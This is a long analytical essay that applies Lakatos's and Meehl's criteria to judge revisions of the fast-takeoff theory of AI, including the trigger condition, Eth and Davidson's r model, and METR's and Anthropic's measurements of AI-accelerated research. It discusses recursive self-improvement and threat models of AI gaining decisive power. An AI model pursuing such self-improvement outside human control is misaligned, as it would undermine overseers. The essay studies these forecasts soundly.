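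Barnes dismisses Musgrave's standard as trivial, because evidence obviously counts for more when no other theory explains it. But the standard is still useful for fast takeoff, since the main question is whether to prefer the theory to gradualism. Temporal novelty is also worth keeping as a safeguard, even though Worrall may be right, in *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), that the order of theory and evidence doesn't matter in itself. People are poor judges of whether they have fudged their own theories, but they can't fudge a forecast to fit results that don't exist yet.

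### Meehl's rule: credit from earlier successes

Even if a repair is not ad hoc, the theory may not be worth repairing. The American psychologist Paul Meehl proposed a rule for this in 1990. ohexel (2025), in *Appraising and Amending Theories*, quotes him as saying that it is not rational to go to so much trouble for a theory unless it already has "money in the bank, an impressive track record". According to lnalborczyk, in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, Meehl thought that past successes justify only repairs that are not ad hoc, and he advised against ad hoc repairs in any case.

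A theory earns credit by predicting things that would be, in Meehl's words, "damn strange coincidences" if the theory were false. A weather theory that predicts rain next April shouldn't impress anyone when it rains. Correctly naming the five days on which it rains would be impressive, and correctly giving the amounts would be more so.

A precise prediction that narrowly misses can deserve more credit than a vague one that succeeds. Suppose a quantity can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. One theory predicts a value above 0, which covers half the range. Another predicts a value between 0.1 and 0.3, which covers a tenth of it. If the measured value is 0.4, only the first prediction is correct, but the second missed by just a twentieth of the range, and Meehl would take the second theory more seriously.

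Vague predictions are especially easy to get right in fields where nearly everything is correlated with everything else. Meehl described a personality questionnaire with 550 items that thousands of people had answered. Men and women differed significantly on all but 43 of them. A psychologist with a worthless theory could pick an item, predict some difference between the sexes, and be right 92 per cent of the time. Similarly, the forecast that AI will keep getting better has come true year after year, but almost any theory of AI would have made it.

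By 1846, Newton's theory had made many successful predictions, so Le Verrier had good reason to look for another planet before he doubted gravity. Early supporters of fast takeoff earned credit for taking human-level AI seriously, but that credit gives little support to the claim that takeoff will be abrupt, because Hanson, who disputes that claim, also took human-level AI seriously.

Meehl's rule is hard on new theories, because none of them has a track record. If everyone followed it strictly, they would abandon most new theories at the first failed prediction. Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently, because they can take decades to produce results. Good's argument is more than sixty years old, but for most of that time there was no AI on which anyone could test it. A sensible compromise is to be more patient with theories that have better records. Someone can reasonably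 defend a theory with few successes, but they should expect other people to lose interest after fewer repairs.

### What polyhedra show about added conditions

Most theories carry an unspoken assumption that nothing else interferes. ohexel notes that when a prediction fails in some cases but not others, researchers commonly make part of this assumption explicit in the theory. Many added conditions arise this way. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1963–64), a dialogue between a teacher and a class, Lakatos studied this process in mathematics, where it is easier to see.

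The class discusses Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If *V* is the number of corners, *E* the number of edges and *F* the number of faces, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The students find exceptions. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many corners, edges and faces, so the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

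One response is to say that the counterexamples are not really polyhedra. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It protects the formula but teaches nothing about solids, and people can repeat it for every new exception. He thought scientists do the same thing when they save a theory by changing what its words mean. A defender of fast takeoff would be doing this if they answered every failed prediction by saying that the system in question was not real AI.

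Another response, exception-barring, restricts the formula to safe cases, such as solids without dents, holes or hollows. The restricted claim is true, but it leaves out solids that fit the formula, such as an L-shaped block, which has a dent but still gives 12 − 18 + 8 = 2. It also doesn't explain why the formula fails for the frame. A supporter of fast takeoff would be making the same move by saying that takeoff will be abrupt except with the kinds of AI that exist today.

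The response that Lakatos thought most fruitful begins with the proof. The French mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy had argued roughly as follows:

1. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. There is now one face fewer, so it is enough to show that *V* − *E* + *F* = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
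3. Remove the triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. Again the total stays the same.
4. A single triangle is left, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

The picture frame fails at step 1 because it can't be stretched flat after one face is removed. Cauchy had tacitly assumed that every polyhedron can be. The repair states this assumption as an explicit condition, which limits the formula to solids that can be stretched flat in this way.

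This also narrows the claim, but it can be an advance for two reasons. First, people can check the condition without counting corners, edges and faces, so a solid could have met the condition and still violated the formula. Second, the condition explains why the frame is an exception, and this suggested a more general formula that covers solids with tunnels as well as ordinary ones. If a solid has *g* tunnels through it, and no face has a hole in it, then *V* − *E* + *F* = 2 − 2*g*. For the frame, *g* is 1, so the formula correctly gives 0.

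An added condition may still exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cube with a square hole drilled through it, which has a tunnel and two ring-shaped faces. The condition excludes this solid because it cannot be stretched flat, even though the formula holds for it (16 vertices − 24 edges + 10 faces = 2). If people keep narrowing the condition whenever an exception appears, they may end up with the irrefutable but worthless claim that the formula is true of all polyhedra for which it is true.

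A trigger for takeoff could also become circular. The claim "Takeoff begins once AI does most AI research by itself" is testable if people can find out how much research AI is doing before they know whether a takeoff has followed. If a supporter refuses to say that AI does most of the research until progress has exploded, the claim is true by definition.

### A checklist for revisions

Anyone who wants to judge a revision of fast takeoff can ask five questions:

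1. **Was the condition in the original text?** Find the passage and its date. If the author stated the condition before the prediction failed, it is not a rescue. If the author stated a weaker version, judge only what has changed.
2. **What does the revised theory now forbid?** Name something that people could observe and that would show the revised theory to be wrong. They must be able to tell whether the condition holds without first looking to see whether takeoff has happened.
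3. **Does the core suggest the change?** Ask whether someone who accepted the core could have proposed the condition before anything had gone wrong.
4. **Has anything new been confirmed?** Say by which standard it is new, and keep predictions that failed apart from predictions that nobody has tested yet.
5. **What content was lost?** List what the old version predicted and the new one does not. Some of it may have been true, like the formula for the L-shaped block.

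## Judging the trigger condition: takeoff begins when AI does AI research

The trigger condition protects fast takeoff from more evidence than any other revision. If takeoff starts only once AI does AI research largely by itself, nothing that happened up to 2026 has tested the claim that takeoff will be abrupt. Critics suspect that defenders added the condition to protect the theory in this way. The condition is older than the failures defenders now use it to explain, but its threshold has risen.

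### How the threshold rose

The most exact versions of the condition are recent. In March 2025 Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, on scientific research in general. That month Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson published a second Forethought analysis, on AI research alone. Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself* (2026) but did not predict that a fast takeoff would follow.

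| Date | Source | What AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | Far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Become "smart enough to do AI theory", though a cascade might start earlier |
| 2014 | Bostrom | Do most of the work of improving itself |
| 2025 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Contribute about as much research effort as all human researchers |
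| 2025 | Eth and Davidson | Do all AI research |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Design and develop its own successor fully autonomously |

The idea that takeoff begins when AI does AI research was in place by 2008, before any of the results that defenders now use it to explain. Bostrom's threshold of "most" dates from 2014, when the race between large AI companies had hardly begun. The later additions are the change from "most" to "all" or "nearly all", and the attempt to measure how close AI is to the threshold.

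Two other changes are less obvious. Good and Yudkowsky set a threshold for what an AI is able to do, while later writers set one for how much of the research it actually does. An AI might be able to do excellent research and still do little of it, perhaps because it costs too much to run or because nobody trusts it yet. Later writers also describe self-improvement differently. In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined a single program that rewrites its own code. Eth and Davidson imagined thousands of copies of a model doing the job of a company's research staff, including running experiments and training the next model. That change follows from how people now build AI, since nobody can improve a large neural network by editing it line by line.

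### Recovery or postponement

A defender can argue that the trigger condition was already part of the theory and that critics overlooked it. Yudkowsky published it in 2008, and a theory about what happens after AI takes over AI research cannot fail while people still do most of that research. On this reading, the close race of 2026 is not evidence against the theory.

A critic can answer that the condition postpones the test. Current models can explain the field's textbooks and write much of its code. That might count as doing AI theory as the phrase was meant in 2008, and no takeoff has followed. The critic expects that whenever AI gets better at research, defenders will find some remaining part of the work that it must do before takeoff can begin.

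The defender is right about where the condition came from. Raising the threshold was legitimate if the theory's own ideas suggest it, and simple arithmetic shows that they do. Suppose that people and AI divide up a research project and AI does its part instantly. If AI does half of the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90 per cent it goes ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the speed-up comes when people have very little left to do. Good could have worked this out in 1965, so the step from "most" to "nearly all" is not arbitrary.

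But the arithmetic also implies that AI will noticeably speed up research in the last years before the trigger. A defender who adopts the sharper condition therefore has to give up the old assumption that there will be little warning. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report that Anthropic had published in February and criticized the company for not considering that AI might substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

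The trigger condition also excuses fewer failed predictions than its defenders sometimes suggest. Four of Yudkowsky's five failed predictions were about the years before takeoff, so whether AI has taken over AI research makes no difference to them. The condition can explain only why no runaway leader has emerged, and Yudkowsky had originally tied his prediction of one mainly to takeoff.

### What the sharper version predicts

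Eth and Davidson turned the condition into a model with one central number. The model describes a company whose AI does all of its AI research and whose stock of chips stays fixed, so the company can make progress only by improving its software. Software efficiency is how much useful work a given set of chips can do, so when it doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality.

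Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double efficiency once, the company must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/*r*), and each further doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before. But the company also has twice as many AI researchers as it had for the last doubling, so the time is only half of what it would otherwise be:

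time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.7, each takes 1.35 times as long, and progress slows down even though AI is still improving itself. The dividing line is *r* = 1. Whether *r* is above 1 is a more exact form, restricted to software, of the question Yudkowsky raised in 2013 about returns on cognitive reinvestment.

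An *r* above 1 is not enough for a fast takeoff, because its speed also depends on how long the first doubling takes. The table shows how long software efficiency would take to double ten times, an increase of about a thousandfold.

| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes one month | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times as long | about 1,500 years | about 9,000 years |
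| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.5 years | 27 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6 months | 3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 2.5 months | 15 months |

According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, better algorithms had been cutting the computation needed to train a model of a given quality to about a third each year, which doubles efficiency every seven and a half months. For the first doubling to take one month, AI would have to speed up research more than sevenfold as soon as it took over. Someone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore assume both a large initial speedup and an *r* above 1. Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it, and *r* must eventually fall as the software approaches the best that is possible.

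Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of the threshold. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated it at about 0.8 from the history of the chess program Stockfish, while data on image recognition give about 1.4. Davidson later used 1.2 as a central guess for AI that has just taken over AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The low end of that range implies no takeoff and the high end implies a takeoff within a few months, so it rules out little. It is also hard to tell how much of the past progress came from researchers and how much from chips, because companies added both at the same time.

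Still, the model makes the sharper version falsifiable. The claim that self-improvement accelerates would be refuted if AI did nearly all of a company's research for several doublings of software efficiency and each doubling took longer than the last, after allowing for new chips. Gradualists who think *r* is below 1 expect this pattern, with progress jumping when AI takes over the work and then slowing from the new level. Under the older wordings, nobody could tell such a jump from the start of an explosion.

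*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a milder forecast from a lower threshold. It multiplies two trends: each year, the same chips can run about ten times as many AI researchers, and companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running them. Together, these make AI research effort grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. Once the two are equal, total effort suddenly grows much faster. The paper predicts a century of technological progress in less than ten years. This would be extraordinary, but it is not a fast takeoff in the sense of days to months, so a defender of the middle core should not count it as one if it happens.

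### The shortage of computing power

The main objection to the model is that researchers have to test their ideas, and AI experiments need large numbers of chips. If a company had a million automated researchers but the same chips as before, most of the researchers might be waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. A common assumption gives labour and computing power equal weight, so that research effort is the square root of their product. If AI labour doubles and the number of chips stays the same, research effort grows only by a factor of about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, or 1.26 times as long when *r* = 1.2. Progress therefore slows down, and would speed up only if *r* were above 2.

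Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If a new algorithm lets the company train a test model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Labour and experiments then double together, and the ratio goes back to 0.89. Past improvements in algorithms have worked this way, which is some evidence for the reply.

It is less convincing for experiments that have to be large. Some methods help only very big models, and tests on small ones cannot reveal this. If much of the progress in AI comes from such methods, a company that cannot get more chips will soon run short of discoveries. The objection therefore depends on how much progress does come from them, which supporters and critics can both investigate by looking at what AI companies are doing now.

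### Measuring how much AI research AI does

METR has the longest-running measure of whether AI could do AI research. It gives models tasks that skilled people have also done and records how long the people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

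The models did much worse on the tasks in the same update that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's employees considered none of the tests useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in mathematics and programming. It is harder for choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

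Gradualists also expect steady exponential growth, so a steady doubling time is not evidence of a takeoff. Progress did speed up at one point, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, linked that acceleration to the first reasoning models, released in 2024, which work through a problem at length before they answer. AI was doing very little AI research at the time, so the likely cause is a new training method that people invented.

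Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates that the company's model, Claude, led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

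*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. Claude was therefore judging its own contribution, though a steady bias in the ratings would not by itself produce a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months. A more serious limitation is that a list of tasks does not show which tasks delay the others. If choosing what to work on is a small part of the list but limits how fast everything else goes, AI could lead 95 per cent of the tasks without making research much faster.

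METR therefore looked at the speed of progress itself. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining data inside Anthropic and interviewing employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's internal index of ability had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

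These numbers are uncertain. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Outsiders can partly check the estimate from the index, but they have to take METR's word for the share due to AI.

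In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration of its AI research from end to end, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved.

In late November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The difference may be partly one of definition. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, while Anthropic reserves the term for AI that develops a successor entirely on its own. Things may also have changed at Google in those weeks. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a formal safety assessment, and a company can release models more often without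 making faster progress.

### Which version expected these results

The speed-up at Anthropic happened while people still led about three-quarters of the research. Gradualists expected this kind of partial acceleration, and so did anyone who followed the arithmetic behind the "nearly all" threshold. Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that a cascade might begin at a more primitive level is also compatible with it. The speed-up fits badly with the view that little will happen until AI crosses the threshold.

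The size of the speed-up surprised people on the gradual side as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast that year. Mowshowitz had expected more and updated only slightly. By Lakatos's criteria, though, a large speed-up confirms only the narrow core claim that AI can accelerate AI research, which gradualists also accept. Nobody has yet observed the self-reinforcing acceleration that is specific to fast takeoff.

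The results do bear on the objection about computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each had supplied half, software would have to improve three times as fast to double total progress while computing power kept growing at its earlier rate. Cotra used a range of two to three times. If labour and experiments count equally, labour must grow by the square of that range, or four to nine times. Cotra raised the figure to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

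When asked, Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure of about twelve times. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since METR's own research has shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Cotra pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation depends on that condition, which is the claim that *r* is high enough.

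Davidson was more cautious about his own theory. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he wrote that the evidence made him expect full automation of AI research much sooner, but only moderately raised his confidence that an intelligence explosion would follow. Better models had produced much more research labour than he expected, and progress had roughly doubled without faster growth in computing power. He thought this ruled out the strongest version of the objection, that extra labour achieves almost nothing unless computing power also grows faster. But a shortage of computing power could still begin to matter later, which he had always considered more plausible. He concluded that progress after automation might or might not accelerate.

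That conclusion seems right. The evidence against the strong objection depends on METR's estimate, and it would be much weaker if the true speed-up were near the bottom of METR's range. Davidson's response is still a good example of how to handle a revision, because he separated the evidence that the trigger is getting closer from the evidence about what will happen after it, and he gave the theory less credit for the first than many enthusiasts did.

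### How to tell whether someone has moved the threshold

The trigger condition may soon be testable. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. If this happens and no takeoff follows, a defender of the theory might say that people still choose the research directions, or that AI must also design the chips and run the factories. These might be real bottlenecks, or they might be the start of an endless series of excuses.

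One test is whether anyone named the missing task before the predicted takeoff failed to happen. METR was already testing research judgement in 2026 and finding that models were bad at it, so a defender who says now that takeoff requires such judgement is making an honest qualification. If a defender first mentions it in 2028, after AI has taken over the rest of AI research, it is an excuse unless measurements show that human judgement is what limits the speed of research. In that case, the defender should be able to say how much faster research would go if AI supplied the judgement too.

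The share of research that AI carries out is a better trigger for takeoff than a threshold based on the speed of progress. Anthropic's safety policy has a speed threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which Cotra explains as progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. This is sensible for a company deciding when to take precautions, but as a trigger for takeoff it would be close to circular, because it measures the faster progress that the trigger is supposed to predict.

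Even a numerical threshold leaves room for argument. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic later said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought it had already done so. None of this shows that anyone changed the threshold, but it does show why someone without a stake in the result should do the measuring.

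Supporters can also lower the threshold by saying that takeoff has begun because Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and progress has doubled. Those who do should accept a test of that claim and concede if progress then levels off.

Finally, the growth figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* limit how long a higher threshold can delay the test. To go from supplying half of all research effort to supplying 95 per cent, AI must go from contributing as much as people do to contributing 19 times as much. If its effort grows 25-fold a year, that takes about eleven months, and reaching 99 per cent takes about seventeen. So a defender who relies on those figures can delay the test by a year or so by raising the threshold from half to nearly all. Anyone who needs a much longer delay must explain why AI's research effort has stopped growing so quickly, and that slowdown would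 also be a failed prediction.

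## Judging the other revisions: computing power, continuity, new designs and who gains the lead

The trigger condition accounts for at most one of Yudkowsky's five failed predictions, the one about a runaway leader. To deal with the other four, supporters of fast takeoff have changed their assumptions about hardware, how smoothly AI improves, which kind of AI will take off and who will lead. Nobody seems to have judged these changes by Lakatos's criteria before, so the verdicts here are provisional.

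It matters who made each change. When an author's prediction fails and the same author changes the theory, both the failure and the change are part of that author's record. When someone else proposes a new theory under the old name, the new theory does not rescue the old one, and the new theory's author is not responsible for other people's predictions.

### Computing power and a large industry

Yudkowsky expected takeoff to come from a good design on modest hardware, but the AI that arrived came from large companies with enormous data centres. He had begun to revise his view by 2017, in an exchange with the AI researcher François Chollet that Sammy Martin (2020) quotes in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*. Yudkowsky said that he had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a program that sets off a loop of self-improvement. He would now ask about "capability gain", or how much more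 powerful an AI becomes with more resources and further optimization. Self-improvement was "only one input" into that question. He had been impressed by programs that got better at Go very quickly without being anything like a seed AI. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of his latest book, Clara Collier writes that he has also admitted he was wrong to doubt neural networks.

Other people made computing power part of the theory itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a rough formula:

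speed of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people and AI put into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, predicts that recalcitrance will be high and rise steeply, but that effort will rise more steeply still. Byrnes (2025) says in *Foom & Doom 1* that this scenario involves millions of person-years of research between unimpressive AI and superintelligence. That much research could be done quickly, since a million copies of an AI, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do ten million person-years of work in a year.

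Unlike the old version, this one predicts that takeoff will start at a company with a great many chips, and that a government could prevent a project from taking off by keeping chips away from it. Supporters have to drop the idea that an unknown team could surprise everyone. They also have to accept a somewhat slower takeoff, since anyone who needs more chips must wait for factories to make them. Large companies have led the field so far, but gradualists expected that too, so it isn't evidence for fast takeoff over their view.

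Commentators disagree about how far Yudkowsky himself has moved. Collier attributes to him and his co-author, Nate Soares, the belief that an AI able to improve its own code will make the amount of computing power "largely irrelevant". A colleague of theirs, replying in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), had never heard Yudkowsky or anyone else seriously suggest this. The early texts support the colleague up to a point. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought an AI might speed up by taking over other people's computers, so he considered computing power useful but did not expect it to be scarce. His and Soares's policy proposal suggests that he has moved only part of the way. They want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Eight of these chips cost a little over $200,000, while the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.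 Yudkowsky and Soares would have less reason to set the limit so low if they were sure that takeoff needed a giant data centre.

For Yudkowsky, this revision is an accommodation, because he changed a failed assumption to fit the facts. The change also moved him closer to what gradualists already thought. For the *AI 2027* forecasters, it is simply their theory, and should be judged on its own predictions. The best objection is that Yudkowsky had called his hardware estimate a very rough guess, and scientists often replace bad guesses. Few people fault Le Verrier for getting Neptune's distance wrong. But his prediction of the planet succeeded anyway, and fast takeoff has had no comparable success.

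### Fast but continuous progress

By 2020 many people who worried about AI no longer expected a single sudden jump. The philosopher Will MacAskill said so on a podcast and found it troubling. The old argument was that one seed AI would rapidly become far more capable and take over, while the newer one was that many AI systems with slightly wrong goals would gradually gain power. The two seemed to share little except the conclusion that AI is uniquely dangerous, and a conclusion deserves some suspicion if people keep it after replacing all their reasons for it.

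Martin replied that the reasons had changed less than MacAskill thought. The old argument shows that an AI better than people at every relevant task could improve itself very quickly. Christiano, the best-known gradualist, accepts this and has said that people who work on AI safety roughly agree on it. They disagree about what happens before such an AI exists. According to Martin, people had become less confident in one specific claim, that progress would be discontinuous.

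Martin calls progress continuous if it follows a single trend, however steep, and discontinuous if the trend itself suddenly changes. Suppose an AI's ability doubles in 32 months, then in 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three doublings take only seven months, but they follow the same rule as the first three, so anyone who noticed the rule early could have predicted them. If each doubling had instead taken 32 months until some threshold and one month after it, no one could have predicted the change from the earlier doublings.

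Most technologies improve continuously, because if someone can build a good version a year from now, someone can usually build a slightly worse version sooner. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several ways, and gunsmiths improved them over centuries. Martin found two kinds of exception. Sometimes hardly anyone is working on a problem, so a small team can make several breakthroughs in a row, as the Wright brothers did with powered flight. And sometimes a technology doesn't work until every part is in place, as with the atomic bomb. Far too many people work on AI for it to resemble early aviation, so a discontinuity would require intelligence to have a threshold like the bomb's.

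The strongest evidence for such a threshold is that humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees, although their brains differ little. Christiano answers, and Martin accepts, that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill in science or technology. Once it began to select for such abilities, they improved rapidly but without a jump. Companies, by contrast, try to make AI useful at every stage, so they should find the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

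Martin also redrew a graph from *Superintelligence*. On Bostrom's curve, progress speeds up abruptly when AI reaches human level and again at the crossover. Martin's curve is about as steep once AI is past human level, but it starts to bend upwards long before that, because AI that helps researchers a little comes before AI that helps them a lot. If the research is equally hard in both cases, AI also reaches human level sooner on Martin's curve.

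This is a real prediction, and the evidence so far favours it. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, while people still led most of the research, fits Martin's curve much better than Bostrom's. But Martin took the prediction from Christiano, who had made it as an opponent of Yudkowsky. The revised theory is also vaguer about the speed of takeoff, which it was supposed to predict. If progress is discontinuous, Martin wrote, we more or less know that a superintelligence will appear out of nowhere and take control, but if it is continuous, the speed is much harder to judge.

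One reader of Martin's essay doubted that the distinction meant anything. If somebody ran a program and it gained "total cosmic power within a millisecond", the reader asked, what evidence could refute a person who insisted that this was continuous progress, only very fast? Martin answered that the question is whether events continue existing trends, and conceded that people read those trends differently. Without a number, "fast but continuous" can describe almost anything. Christiano has supplied one by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would be hard to miss.

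Yudkowsky has not adopted this revision. He and Soares answer "Probably" to the title question of *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that many measures of AI rise smoothly, but point out that a reactor's *k* also rises smoothly from just below 1 to just above it, and the result is a runaway reaction. They say nobody knows what AI would need. It might be only another three- or fourfold increase in size, roughly the difference between a chimpanzee's brain and a person's, or it might be a new architecture and ten more years of science.

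Their own figures show why this is hard to test. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and an unofficial estimate gives GPT-4 about 1.8 trillion. That is about 1,200 times as many, or about five successive fourfold increases. Some of these increases made AI much more useful, but none set off a takeoff. Supporters can always say that the threshold is one increase further on, so it can be adjusted to fit the evidence until someone commits to a value.

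The move to continuous progress is mostly a concession to gradualists rather than a defence of fast takeoff, though it was made openly and for good reasons. The best objection to this judgment is that the middle core survives. Continuous progress can still take AI from human level to far beyond it in a few months, and people who expect that still believe in a fast takeoff, even if they no longer expect it to come as a surprise.

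### A different kind of AI

Byrnes thinks the same steady progress has no bearing on takeoff because large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, are the wrong kind. In his view they will not become superintelligent, "not soon, not ever". He thinks somebody will find a different design that learns more like the human brain, probably in 5 to 25 years, and that this AI will take off.

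His main evidence is the brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building it fit into a small genome. Yet people learned to farm, do science and build rockets without any change to the brain's design. Nobody knows how the algorithm works, despite decades of research and billions of dollars. So there is at least one powerful way of learning that AI researchers have not discovered.

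Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level version of the new AI from scratch, though he thinks researchers would in practice use something like ten data-centre chips. He estimates that going from a seemingly irrelevant system to superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and 0 to 2 years of calendar time. At the low end, a single training run might go from one to the other within a week.

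Byrnes expects such a short gap because the two kinds of AI learn differently. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them capable quickly but, he thinks, leaves them stuck near what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, like AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. That is slow at first, but nothing in particular stops it at human level. Byrnes gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua who invented a grammatical language without having one around them, which a language model trained on text without grammar would not do.

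In terms of Bostrom's formula, Byrnes expects a fast takeoff because recalcitrance will be low. His argument does not require anyone's effort to increase or AI to improve itself. Self-improvement might shorten the process, but he thinks Yudkowsky overrates it, because an AI that can do excellent AI research has already passed "the critical and controversial part".

Byrnes reverses Lakatos's usual pattern of revision by replacing the central mechanism and keeping nearly all of Yudkowsky's auxiliary hypotheses, including the small team, the modest hardware, the lack of warning and the decisive lead. Several of the failed predictions become viable again, because on his account people have been testing them on the wrong kind of AI. The trigger condition also stops mattering, since takeoff could begin while AI does no AI research.

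Greenblatt and Scott Alexander have made predictions about a new design that conflict with Byrnes's. Greenblatt replied to Byrnes directly. Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), argued against people who think the need for a new design puts advanced AI safely far off.

| | Byrnes | Greenblatt | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the first powerful version | A few chips | A very large cluster | The data centres that companies already have |
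| Starting point | An obscure system that hardly anyone uses | A weak version, perhaps combined with language models | Wherever language models stop improving |
| What follows | Superintelligence within two years, perhaps within days | Most likely six months to a few years of rapid progress | Progress at about the same rate as before |

Greenblatt expects the new design, like other technologies, to appear first in a poor version. He expects someone to use a much bigger cluster to train an AI that automates large parts of AI research, more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He also doubts that a simple idea is quick to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers needed many years to get from that core to the models of 2025. Byrnes answers that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do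 impressive things but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. He cannot think of one. Greenblatt suggests inefficiency, because the first version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain, and reducing that would take time.

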